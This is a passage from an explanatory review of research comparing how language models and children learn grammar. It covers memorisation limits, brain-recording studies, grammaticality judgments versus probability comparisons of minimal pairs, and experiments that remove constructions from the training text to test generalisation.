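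Morris and colleagues observed this change in small models trained on web text. When the training set was small enough, the models memorised individual passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better, after first getting worse at this (a pattern called double descent). Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training text word for word hardly more often than passages they had never seen. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. Ordinary web text repeats famous speeches and software licences many times, and a large model can still memorise these.

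Facts take up far more of a model's limited capacity than rules of grammar do. A stranger's birthday can't be predicted from other people's birthdays, so a model has to store each one separately, and most are useful in only a handful of texts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than they think English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, but only if training repeats each fact many times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. Larger models therefore keep gaining facts long after they have enough room for grammar. Hinton's observation that chatbots know thousands of times more than people is about facts, and a person who knows a hundredth as many proper names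 as a model may know English grammar just as well.

A model's space is limited, but it could still store patches for particular constructions instead of learning the real rule of agreement. A million patches, at 100 bits each, would take up 100 million bits, about 0.3% of the 29 billion available.

### What a child hears

Estimates vary, but a child typically hears a few million words a year and has heard fewer than 100 million by the age of about 13. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text are roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. Reading them aloud at 150 words a minute, day and night, would take about 140,000 years. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, estimate that the training text of language models equals hundreds or thousands of years of listening, which is much too low for a model trained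 on 15 trillion tokens.

Children also seem to retain much more from each word than language models do. Mollica and Piantadosi's total of 12.5 million bits works out at 1,900 bits a day for 18 years, or about 0.1 bits per word over roughly 100 million words. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters has the capacity to retain at most about 0.002 bits per token. The comparison somewhat overstates children's efficiency, because they also learn what words mean by seeing, touching and being corrected, while the model has only text.

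The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much grammar a network can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Its main track limits the training text to 100 million words and a smaller track to 10 million, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. GPT-BERT, a model by Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo, won both tracks in 2024. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. When trained on 100 million words, it scored the grammatical sentence higher in 86% of the minimal pairs in BLiMP, compared with 81% when trained on 10 million. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%, the version trained on 100 million words scored only 58%.

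The gap fits how often rules and facts appear in text. Text equal to the amount of language a child encounters contains an enormous number of verbs that agree with their subjects, but it mentions most facts about the world rarely or never. So the trillions of tokens that commercial models train on can't be necessary for most of the grammar that BLiMP tests. It is less clear whether a network learns as a child does. BabyLM models go through the same text many times, whereas children hear most sentences once. The organisers also found in 2024 that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training.

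### Layers and the timing of brain responses

A model and a brain could also process sentences in similar ways, even if they differ in size and experience. Goldstein and colleagues looked for such similarities in nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and took each word's vector from every layer.

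They then used linear regression to predict the signal at each electrode from the vectors of one layer at a time, at 161 moments from two seconds before the start of a word to two seconds after it. They tested each prediction on words left out of the fit and noted the moment at which each layer predicted the signal best. In and around Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in language, this moment came later for later layers, with a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's number and its best moment. The correlation was 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe, but a third area, close to the part of the brain that first processes sound, showed no such order. At the front tip of the temporal lobe, the best moments for the first and last layers were about half a second apart. These figures are for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but the order also appeared for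 words it did not, and with Llama 2.

The model's real layers followed the timing of the brain significantly better than artificial layers made by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The researchers made 10,000 sets of these artificial layers to test a less interesting explanation for the match, which is that the early layers still mostly describe the previous word, the late ones mostly describe the current word, and those in between gradually blend the two.

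Goldstein and colleagues also tested features from traditional linguistics: speech sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning. These correlated with the brain signal too, but less strongly, and the times when their correlations peaked followed no clear order. The researchers take this as evidence for language models over symbolic theories. However, the syntactic features recorded only the word classes of a word and of three words related to it in the sentence's structure, far less than a full description of phrases within phrases. The researchers acknowledge that a better symbolic version might do as well as the models or better.

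The order of the layers is a real similarity, but a loose one. Any system that first identifies a word and then works out its role in context will have early and late stages, so two such systems could have stages that match in order even if the stages themselves do different things. The stages also differ in that the model's are successive layers, while the brain's were successive moments in the same area.

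Some of the matches came before the word had begun. Researchers have often read this as a sign that the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, show that relationships between words in the text can also produce these early matches. For example, "York" often follows "New", so the vector for "York" contains information about "New". It can therefore help predict the brain's response to "New", even if the listener does not expect "York". Antonello, in *Language Models*, a commentary on this research, also concludes that the apparent traces of future words may come from the statistics of language. The brain may well predict words, but early matches alone are not enough to prove it.

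### Prediction inside phrases and across them

Surprisal allows a more direct test, because a brain that predicts should respond more strongly to words it did not expect. In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026), Zou, Poeppel, Ding and colleagues studied whether this response depends on phrases. They ran three experiments, each with 17 to 19 people, using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants listened to Chinese, and the researchers used GPT-2 to calculate the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning.

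The brain's response followed surprisal more closely when the morpheme continued a phrase or sentence than when it began a new one. The size of this difference depended on how certain the boundary was. The team then found the same pattern in electrode recordings of people listening to English stories.

GPT-2's surprisal may be a worse measure of human expectation at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible. The researchers checked this by having people guess the next morpheme. Human guesses agreed less with GPT-2 at the start of sentences, but this drop in agreement was smaller than the drop in the brain recordings, and there was none at the start of phrases within a sentence. Poor estimates of surprisal can therefore explain only part of the result.

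The Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, where some of the team work, says the brain balances accurate prediction against limited working memory (ESI, 2026). It also says the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The evidence shows that people predict less precisely across phrase boundaries. Still, the claim points to a difference in what the brain and a language model optimize. The training formula gives the first word of a phrase the same weight as any other, and a transformer can use every earlier token whether or not a phrase has ended.

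Reading experiments show another limit of surprisal. In "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over", most readers first take "the soup" to be what the cook stirred, and have to revise the structure at "boiled". Timkey and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading syntactically difficult sentences and compared them with 409 kinds of surprisal estimates from language models. Surprisal accounted well for the early effects of reaching the word that settles the structure, but not for how much people then went back and reread. The probability of "boiled" indicates how unexpected the word is, but not how much work it takes to revise the structure, which may require a person to start the sentence again. A model can instead adjust its vectors when it reaches the word.

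### Who brought what to whom

Ordinary stories are a poor test of whether brains and models represent sentence structure alike, because different sentences usually contain different words. A model that ignores word order can still distinguish a sentence about a film crew from one about a wedding. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. The sentences within each group use much the same words. One sentence was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in another version the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

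Thirty people read each sentence, usually four times, in a brain scanner that measures blood flow. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the sentences were according to each of several computer models. They then measured how well each model's similarities matched those from the brain activity. The important pairs were the 918, out of 5,778, in which both sentences came from the same group. The results below are for these pairs in the brain's language areas.

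| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with brain similarities |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role, such as agent or location | 0.070 |

When the researchers included all 5,778 pairs, every model had a positive correlation, because differences in vocabulary were enough to tell most sentences apart. This supports their criticism that transformers in earlier studies may have matched the brain mainly because they represent word meanings well. The researchers cite experiments in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity, and others in which shuffling the words of a sentence made only a modest difference.

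The transformers did worst on the swapped sentences, scoring two sentences with the same words in different roles as more similar than the brain data suggested. Models with explicit roles did better, though a correlation of 0.070 is still very small. Similarity ratings from 502 other people also had almost no correlation with the brain similarities for the 918 pairs. Fodor and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences directly and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A poor match with these scans doesn't by itself show that a model has misunderstood the sentences, because human judgements matched them poorly too.

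The five transformers in the average turned each sentence into a single vector, and the comparison depended on the distances between those vectors. A model may record who brought what to whom without that information affecting the distances much. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ratings for the 918 pairs, higher than any other method. They had also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the model that best matched the brain.

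## Testing grammar by asking the model and by measuring its probabilities

Fodor and colleagues obtained GPT-4's similarity ratings by asking for them. Researchers can test a model's grammar the same way, by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and the same sentences.

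### Asking for a judgment

Linguists have long collected evidence by asking people whether sentences sound right. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, did this with three OpenAI models, two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement, adjective order and nested clauses. One ungrammatical sentence, slightly shortened, was "\*The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which lacks a verb for "the athlete".

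The models answered 57% of the questions correctly, when a model that always said yes would have scored 50%. They said yes to three quarters of the questions. Text-davinci-003 said yes 89% of the time and was 56% accurate overall, so it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but also more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked about every sentence ten times, and roughly one answer in five differed from the previous answer about the same sentence. The 80 native speakers who judged the same sentences were more accurate and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason yet to adopt such models as theories of human language.

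Answering their question correctly requires knowing grammar, understanding what "grammatically correct" means, and answering truthfully, so a small child who speaks well might also fail.

### Comparing two probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammar being tested, and measured the probability of both. The GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time, except with nested clauses. People also do badly on nested clauses, and judged them correctly only 47% of the time.

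Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question with the exact instructions that the human judges had seen, which asked for one of two letters as an answer. The two GPT-3 models still scored close to chance, even though they had nearly always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. This is strong evidence that the question tests something besides grammar.

Some of the models' mistakes may also have been errors in the answer key. The key marked "themselves" as wrong when it referred to one person, a use many speakers accept. It also marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human judges accepted them.

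Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the human judges when asked. Dentella's team replied that the test sentences had been online by then, so the newer models might have trained on them. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) avoided textbook wording and asked GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. One test used a question word that belongs to two clauses at once, as in "Which book did John read and Mary review?" Adding "it" after "read" makes the sentence ungrammatical. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for 83% of these items in English but only 29% in Norwegian. It scored 100% on English questions that require moving the right auxiliary verb to the front. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the best models of 2026 probably do better.

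Companies often don't release the probabilities their commercial models assign to text, so outside researchers may have to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. But a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model follows the rule in its own sentences. Its training text includes linguistics textbooks, so it may be able to identify a violation from what they say about it.

### Messages and errors

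Comparing probabilities tests grammar only if the two sentences match closely. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans expired". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of how people produce text to derive when a difference in probability reveals something about grammar.

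In their model, a writer first has a message *m* to express. The writer then either puts it into words according to the grammar (*G* = 1) or makes an error (*G* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\;\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,\,G=g)\;P(G=g\mid m)\;P(m)$$

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. They also assume that errors are rare and have a probability of about ε for every message. If a writer could make any of K errors at a given step, each particular error has a probability of about ε/K, and two particular errors together have a probability of about (ε/K)².

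Suppose that *s* is the grammatical wording of *m*. The error-free route to *s* has a probability of (1 − ε)P(*m*), which is close to P(*m*). Other messages can lead to *s* only through errors, so they add little unless some of them are far more common than *m*. This gives

$$\log P(s)\approx \log P(m)$$

An ungrammatical string *s′* has no error-free route. Almost all its probability comes from messages whose correct wording is one error away. If *m* is by far the most likely of these, then

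$$\log P(s')\approx \log P(m)+\log\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the probability of the message and leaves log(K/ε), the amount by which the error lowers the log probability. This justifies using minimal pairs. If the two strings express different messages, the message probabilities don't cancel, and the ungrammatical string will be more probable whenever its message is more than K/ε times as common as the other.

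Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People mostly write about Earth's moon and rarely about several moons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message about the moon has a probability of one in a million, the message about several moons one in ten billion, and any particular error one in a thousand. The three relevant strings then have the following probabilities.

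| String | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | common message, no error | 10⁻⁶ |
| \*The moon emerge | common message, one error | 10⁻⁹ |
| The moons emerge | rare message, no error | 10⁻¹⁰ |

GPT-2 shows the same reversal, giving "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". These strings are the wrong pair to compare, even though they differ by only one letter. Anyone who reads "\*The moon emerge" will take it as an error for "The moon emerges", because that message is much more common than "The moons emerge". The right comparison is therefore with "The moon emerges", which in the table is a thousand times as probable as the string with the error. An experimenter who used "The moons emerge" instead would wrongly conclude that the model hasn't learned agreement.

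### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for English, and two models trained on Chinese text for Chinese.

The two sentences in a minimal pair share a message, so their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs. They were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less alike in meaning. This is the least demanding of the tests. The two sentences share most of their words, so a table of word counts would presumably show the same pattern.

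Human judgments provide a better test. If the message cancels out, the difference in log probability between the two sentences reflects the penalty for the error, and so should the difference in how acceptable people find them. Hu and colleagues used existing ratings of example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax, each rated separately on a seven-point scale. In both languages, the differences in ratings correlated with the differences in log probability. The English correlation was weaker for pairs that matched less well, as the account predicts, but Chinese showed no clear sign of this.

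Finally, if researchers pool all the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, because the sentences being compared now convey different messages. Hu and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neither raw probability nor any of four versions adjusted for factors such as sentence length and word frequency scored above 0.75. Within pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

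### Should there be a threshold?

Leivada, who co-wrote the 2023 study, considers this poor separation a serious problem. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. She and her colleagues argued in 2024 that if a model's probabilities reflect a grammar, there should be a cut-off that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For the two GPT-3 models, even the best possible cut-off classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, almost the same as the models' accuracy when asked.

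No cut-off on raw probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most about 2⁴⁹ strings can be as probable as that one. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and nearly all of them must be less probable than "Snails died the old". The same is true of any model that gives an ungrammatical string a probability above zero, however well it knows the grammar. This doesn't rule out a cut-off on a corrected score, such as the average log probability per word, but none of the corrected scores that Hu and colleagues tried gave a cut-off that worked.

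Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) sharpen the objection in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They point out that most experiments with minimal pairs include only one kind of fault. If every bad sentence is ungrammatical, a drop in probability will look like a sign of ungrammaticality, even though other faults could cause the same drop. So they took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less common, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is an odd thing to want, and "cold laptops" makes no sense.

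All eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested gave the nonsensical sentences a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones. Seven models gave the odd sentences about the same probability as the ungrammatical ones, and the eighth gave the odd sentences a lower probability. They conclude that probability is too blunt a measure to reveal what a model knows about syntax.

Their results do show that nobody can tell from the size of a drop in probability whether the cause is grammar or meaning. But the account of messages and errors predicts this. "Water cold" expresses the same message as "cold water" with one error, while "cold laptops" expresses a message that hardly anyone would ever have, and an error need not lower the probability more than a bizarre message does. The ungrammatical sentences were also fairly mild. "A glass of water cold" could continue with "enough to hurt his teeth",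 so the sentence becomes ungrammatical only when it ends there. Minimal pairs can still be used to test grammar because they keep the message the same, but the experimenter must already know which sentence is grammatical.

A model's internal vectors might provide a usable cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences even though its probabilities don't. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the copies using the model's internal vectors. On three English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the classifier separated the two better than probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, as it should be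 if it detects grammar rather than plausibility. It also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the classifier scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability.

However, in tests of 25 open models, Li and Kim (2026, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*) found that a fixed cut-off on an even simpler internal measure was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs. The evidence so far suggests that models hold some general information about whether a sentence is grammatical, but that this information does not cleanly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

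### Two-by-two designs

Even a well-matched pair of sentences can give a misleading result. A model that always gives "are" a higher probability than "is" will get every sentence with a plural subject right, even though its choice of verb doesn't depend on the subject. To detect this, experimenters test both verb forms with singular and plural subjects.

| | are | is |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | grammatical | ungrammatical |
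| The key to the cabinets … | ungrammatical | grammatical |

Comparing along a row changes only the verb. Comparing down a column changes only the subject, so a general preference for one verb form doesn't affect the result. Futrell and Mahowald report that, along the rows, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb in every case with a plural subject but in only 79% of cases with a singular one. Down the columns, "is" was more probable after the singular subject every time, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject 95% of the time. So GPT-2 almost always responds to whether the subject is singular or plural, and some of its errors along the rows come from other influences on the verb.

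Filler–gap dependencies need the same design, because they work in both directions: a filler requires a gap, and a gap requires a filler. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, tested GPT-2 with sets of four sentences like these:

| Sentence | Filler | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| I remember what the nurse should administer \_\_ to the patient | yes | yes |
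| \*I remember what the nurse should administer the new medicine to the patient | yes | no |
| \*I remember that the nurse should administer \_\_ to the patient | no | yes |
| I remember that the nurse should administer the new medicine to the patient | no | no |

If GPT-2 has learned that gaps need fillers, "to the patient" should have a lower surprisal right after "administer" when the sentence began with "what" than when it began with "that". It did in 96% of the sets. If GPT-2 has also learned that fillers need gaps, "the new medicine" should have a higher surprisal after "what", and it did in all of them. Each comparison measures the surprisal of the same words in both sentences, so word frequency can't explain the result.

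Inside an island such as an "after" clause, however, it should make no difference whether the sentence began with "what" or "that". An earlier study that Wilcox and colleagues cite found that GPT-2 predicted gaps less strongly, as it should, in eight kinds of island. But a model could pass this test with the cruder rule of never predicting a gap inside an "after" clause. English has an exception to that rule, called a parasitic gap. In "I know who the nurse admitted \_\_ after she inspected \_\_ yesterday", the second gap is possible because there is another gap before the "after" clause. A filler should make this second gap easier to predict, but for GPT-2 it made no difference, which suggests that the model had learned the cruder rule. When Johnsen asked GPT-4 to rate English sentences with parasitic gaps, its ratings were almost perfect. The method was different, so the two results are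 hard to compare, but not all language models seem to share GPT-2's failure.

GPT-2 also failed on the pronoun "herself". In "The author with the senators hurt herself", the pronoun has to match "author", not the nearer noun "senators". GPT-2 preferred "herself" to "themselves" in only 21% of such cases, but it got "himself" right 89% of the time. A speaker who applies one rule for matching pronouns with their nouns wouldn't do so much worse with "herself". "Herself" is rarer than "himself" in most text, and how well GPT-2 follows the rule seems to depend on the particular word.

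### BLiMP and other languages

Experiments like these use a few dozen carefully built sets of sentences. BLiMP is much larger, with about 67,000 English minimal pairs in 67 groups, which a program generated from templates. Its size makes it useful for comparing models, but it does less to prevent shortcuts. One item contrasts "These dogs like to jump" with "\*These dogs likes to jump". The subject and verb are adjacent, so a table of word-pair counts can solve it if "dogs like" is more frequent than "dogs likes". Futrell and Mahowald note that BLiMP doesn't explicitly control for the frequency of such sequences, which helps explain why even an n-gram model can score fairly well.

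The more informative items exclude shortcuts by putting misleading words between the subject and the verb, or between the filler and the gap. Experimenters can also exclude shortcuts by removing the relevant sentences from the text they train a model on.

Researchers have since built similar collections for other languages, including Dutch, Russian and Chinese, and one called MultiBLiMP that covers many languages. Wang and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 on Dutch and Chinese pairs. The figures are the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence had the higher average log probability per token.

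| Model | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 62% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the Chinese scores are poor. The models trained on far more English than Chinese, and Dutch is closely related to English. But the two collections test different constructions, so the gap between the columns doesn't reflect only how well the models know each language. Part of the gap also comes from using probabilities to measure that knowledge. Wang and colleagues applied their classifier, which had trained only on English sentences, to the internal vectors of Gemma 2 9B. It chose the right Chinese sentence 75% of the time, compared with 62% for probability, so the model evidently held more information about Chinese grammar than its probabilities reflected. In Dutch, the classifier was slightly less accurate than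 probability, at 84%.

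## Testing whether models generalise beyond their training text

A model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair because its training text contained that sentence, or hundreds like it. Memorising also comes in degrees. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) gives the example of "a beautiful five days in Texas", which is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A model might have stored this phrase word for word, or as a pattern that allows other states in place of Texas. It needs a much more general pattern to accept "an astonishing 200 pages", and that pattern must also limit which adjectives can appear if the model is to reject "\*a blue five pencils", as English speakers do.

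To test how much a model's preference for grammatical sentences depends on memorised examples, researchers delete or rewrite every sentence they can find in the training text that contains a particular construction. They then train a new model from random weights on the resulting text and score minimal pairs as before. If the filter worked and the new model still prefers the grammatical sentences, it can't have copied that preference from examples of the construction.

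Every change to the training text requires training new models, so researchers use small ones. Misra and Mahowald trained 114 models, each for 21 hours on one graphics processor. Each model had 97 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about 18 million parameters on text that fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule for agreement, then tested which rule they had learned. The text consisted of 50,000 English-like sentences that a program generated from a small grammar. Some sentences separate the subject from the verb, such as "my zebra by the yak swims", although Futrell and Mahowald describe the two as always adjacent in this text. The noun just before the verb always matches the subject in number.

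In the test, the models had to choose between "swims" and "swim" after phrases such as "my zebra by the yaks". A model following the linear rule would score 0%, and one following the hierarchical rule would score 100%. The models scored close to 100%.

The first noun of a sentence was always the subject of the main verb, so a model could still match the verb to that noun without representing phrases. The researchers therefore checked the other verbs in each sentence too. This shortcut gets every verb right in only 33% of the test sentences, and the models did much better.

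Ahuja and colleagues also tried other training goals, such as predicting only the last part of a text, and other tasks, such as turning statements into questions. Models learned the hierarchical rule consistently across tasks only when trained to predict every token, and even then some runs failed. On English questions, five runs with different random seeds averaged about 75%, with some reaching 100% and others falling well short.

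Their explanation is that phrases make the text as a whole simpler to describe, even though the linear rule looks simpler for a single verb. They compared four grammars using Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a grammar *G* in the light of the data *D*:

$$\log P(G\mid D)=\log P(G)+\log P(D\mid G)+\text{constant}$$

*P*(*G*) is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules, and *P*(*D*|*G*) is the probability that the grammar gives to the training sentences. The negative logarithms of these probabilities work like code lengths, the first for writing down the grammar and the second for writing down the sentences with its help. The best grammar has the shortest total length. The calculation treats each sentence as a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The researchers made one dataset with 120 such sentence types and another with only 12.

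| Grammar | Cost of grammar (120 types) | Cost of sentences (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, hierarchical rule | 367 | 639 | 1,006 | 203 |
| Word order, linear rule | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
| Any word class after any other | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | 172 |

With 120 types, the grammar with phrases gives the shortest description of the sentences, because the linear grammar needs many more rules to produce the same variety, but with 12 types, a grammar that lets any word class follow any other gives a shorter one. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of those 12 types scored about 50% on the agreement test, so they applied neither rule more often than the other.

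Two datasets are weak evidence for a general explanation, and a network that behaves like the best grammar may not contain that grammar. But if the explanation is right, training on ordinary text should lead models to generalise using phrases, because ordinary text has far more than 120 sentence types.

### A beautiful five days

Misra and Mahowald searched real text, the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, for the "a beautiful five days" construction and found 2,448 examples, about one in every 4,700 sentences. They then tested models on 2,027 phrases that were not in the text and that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each phrase had four damaged versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the others left out the article, the adjective or the number. A model passed only if it scored the intact phrase above all four, which happens by chance 6.25% of the time.

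Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the time, and models trained on the same text without the 2,448 examples passed 47% of the time. N-gram models never passed, even when trained on the full text, so counts of short word sequences can't explain the result.

The search might have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in a sample that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand. To test whether a few stray examples could teach a construction, they replaced 300 of the real ones with scrambled versions, such as "ninety whopping a pages". This made almost no difference. Even when they scrambled all the examples they had found, over two thousand in total, the models passed only 37% of the tests for the scrambled pattern. Models that had not seen the real construction did better than that on the tests for it.

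Something else in the text must therefore help the models learn the real construction. Misra and Mahowald suspected related phrases, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which also treat a plural amount as a single unit. When they deleted about 63,000 of these along with the construction itself, the models' scores for the construction dropped clearly. Deleting some 16,000 phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect. Deleting a much larger amount of unrelated text lowered the scores less, so the drop was not due to having less text.

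One of the effects may be shallow, because "a" is about 15 times as likely to come before an adjective as before a number, which alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "\*a five beautiful days". When the researchers made the two orders equally frequent, scores fell for both the transformers and a 4-gram model. Removing the related constructions hardly affected the 4-gram model, so the effect of their removal on the transformers is better evidence of generalisation.

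The experiment tests only the form of the construction. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports a similar experiment with "let alone" and related phrases, in which models of about the same scale generalised to the form but not the meaning.

### These two fluffy dogs

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "\*fluffy two dogs". This order follows the meaning. "Fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and a word like "these" picks out the whole group, so the adjective stands closest to the noun and "these" farthest from it. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) cites a survey in which 472 of 576 languages had an order that fits the meaning in this way. People also tend to choose such an order when they learn an invented language from phrases that each contain a noun and only one modifier.

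Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld put language models in a similar position. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that had more than one of these modifiers. For instance, "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one copy of the sentence and "two dogs" in another. They trained five models at each of three sizes and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases in both orders.

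| Parameters | Chose the human-like order | "These two dogs" type only |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76% | 94% |
| 110 million | 73% | 94% |
| 350 million | 70% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models had never seen the combinations, so they can't have memorised their order. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tested a shallower explanation based on how strongly words go together. "Fluffy" occurs with few nouns and "these" with almost any, so a learner might simply put words with stronger ties to the noun closer to it. They measured these ties with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. On average the ties followed the human-like order, but for individual phrases they predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time.

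The rewritten text still contained a good deal of evidence about word order, because the filter did not count "the" as a modifier and so left in phrases like "the two dogs". A model that has learned to treat "these" like "the" could then place "these" before "two". That would be a generalisation, but a smaller one than learning that word order follows meaning. Treating "these" like "the" would not help with "two fluffy dogs", where the models' preference was weaker.

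The models' preference was weakest with "these" and an adjective, whereas people who learn invented languages usually show their strongest preference with that combination.

### Evidence that the filters leave behind

Direct evidence for a rule consists of sentences that contain the construction, and it can be a tiny part of the text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used deliberately broad filters for two rules of English grammar, which removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences in a BabyLM text. Everything else remains available as indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but from which a learner can still learn something about it. For example, "a few days" is indirect evidence for "a beautiful five days".

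Misra and Mahowald had to guess which relatives might matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect evidence without guessing. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and examined 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For every training sentence, they estimated how much giving it more weight would strengthen the model's preference for the grammatical sentences. Roughly, a sentence scores highly if training on it changes the parameters in the same direction as training on the minimal pairs would. They set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained.

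For all 15 phenomena, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. The evidence was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing the sentences that mattered for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they partly or fully met the structural conditions for the phenomenon much more often, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. This supports the idea that models learn from structure as well as from particular words. But Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in place when they retrained. Their result shows which other sentences help, but a model with no direct examples might rely on different ones.

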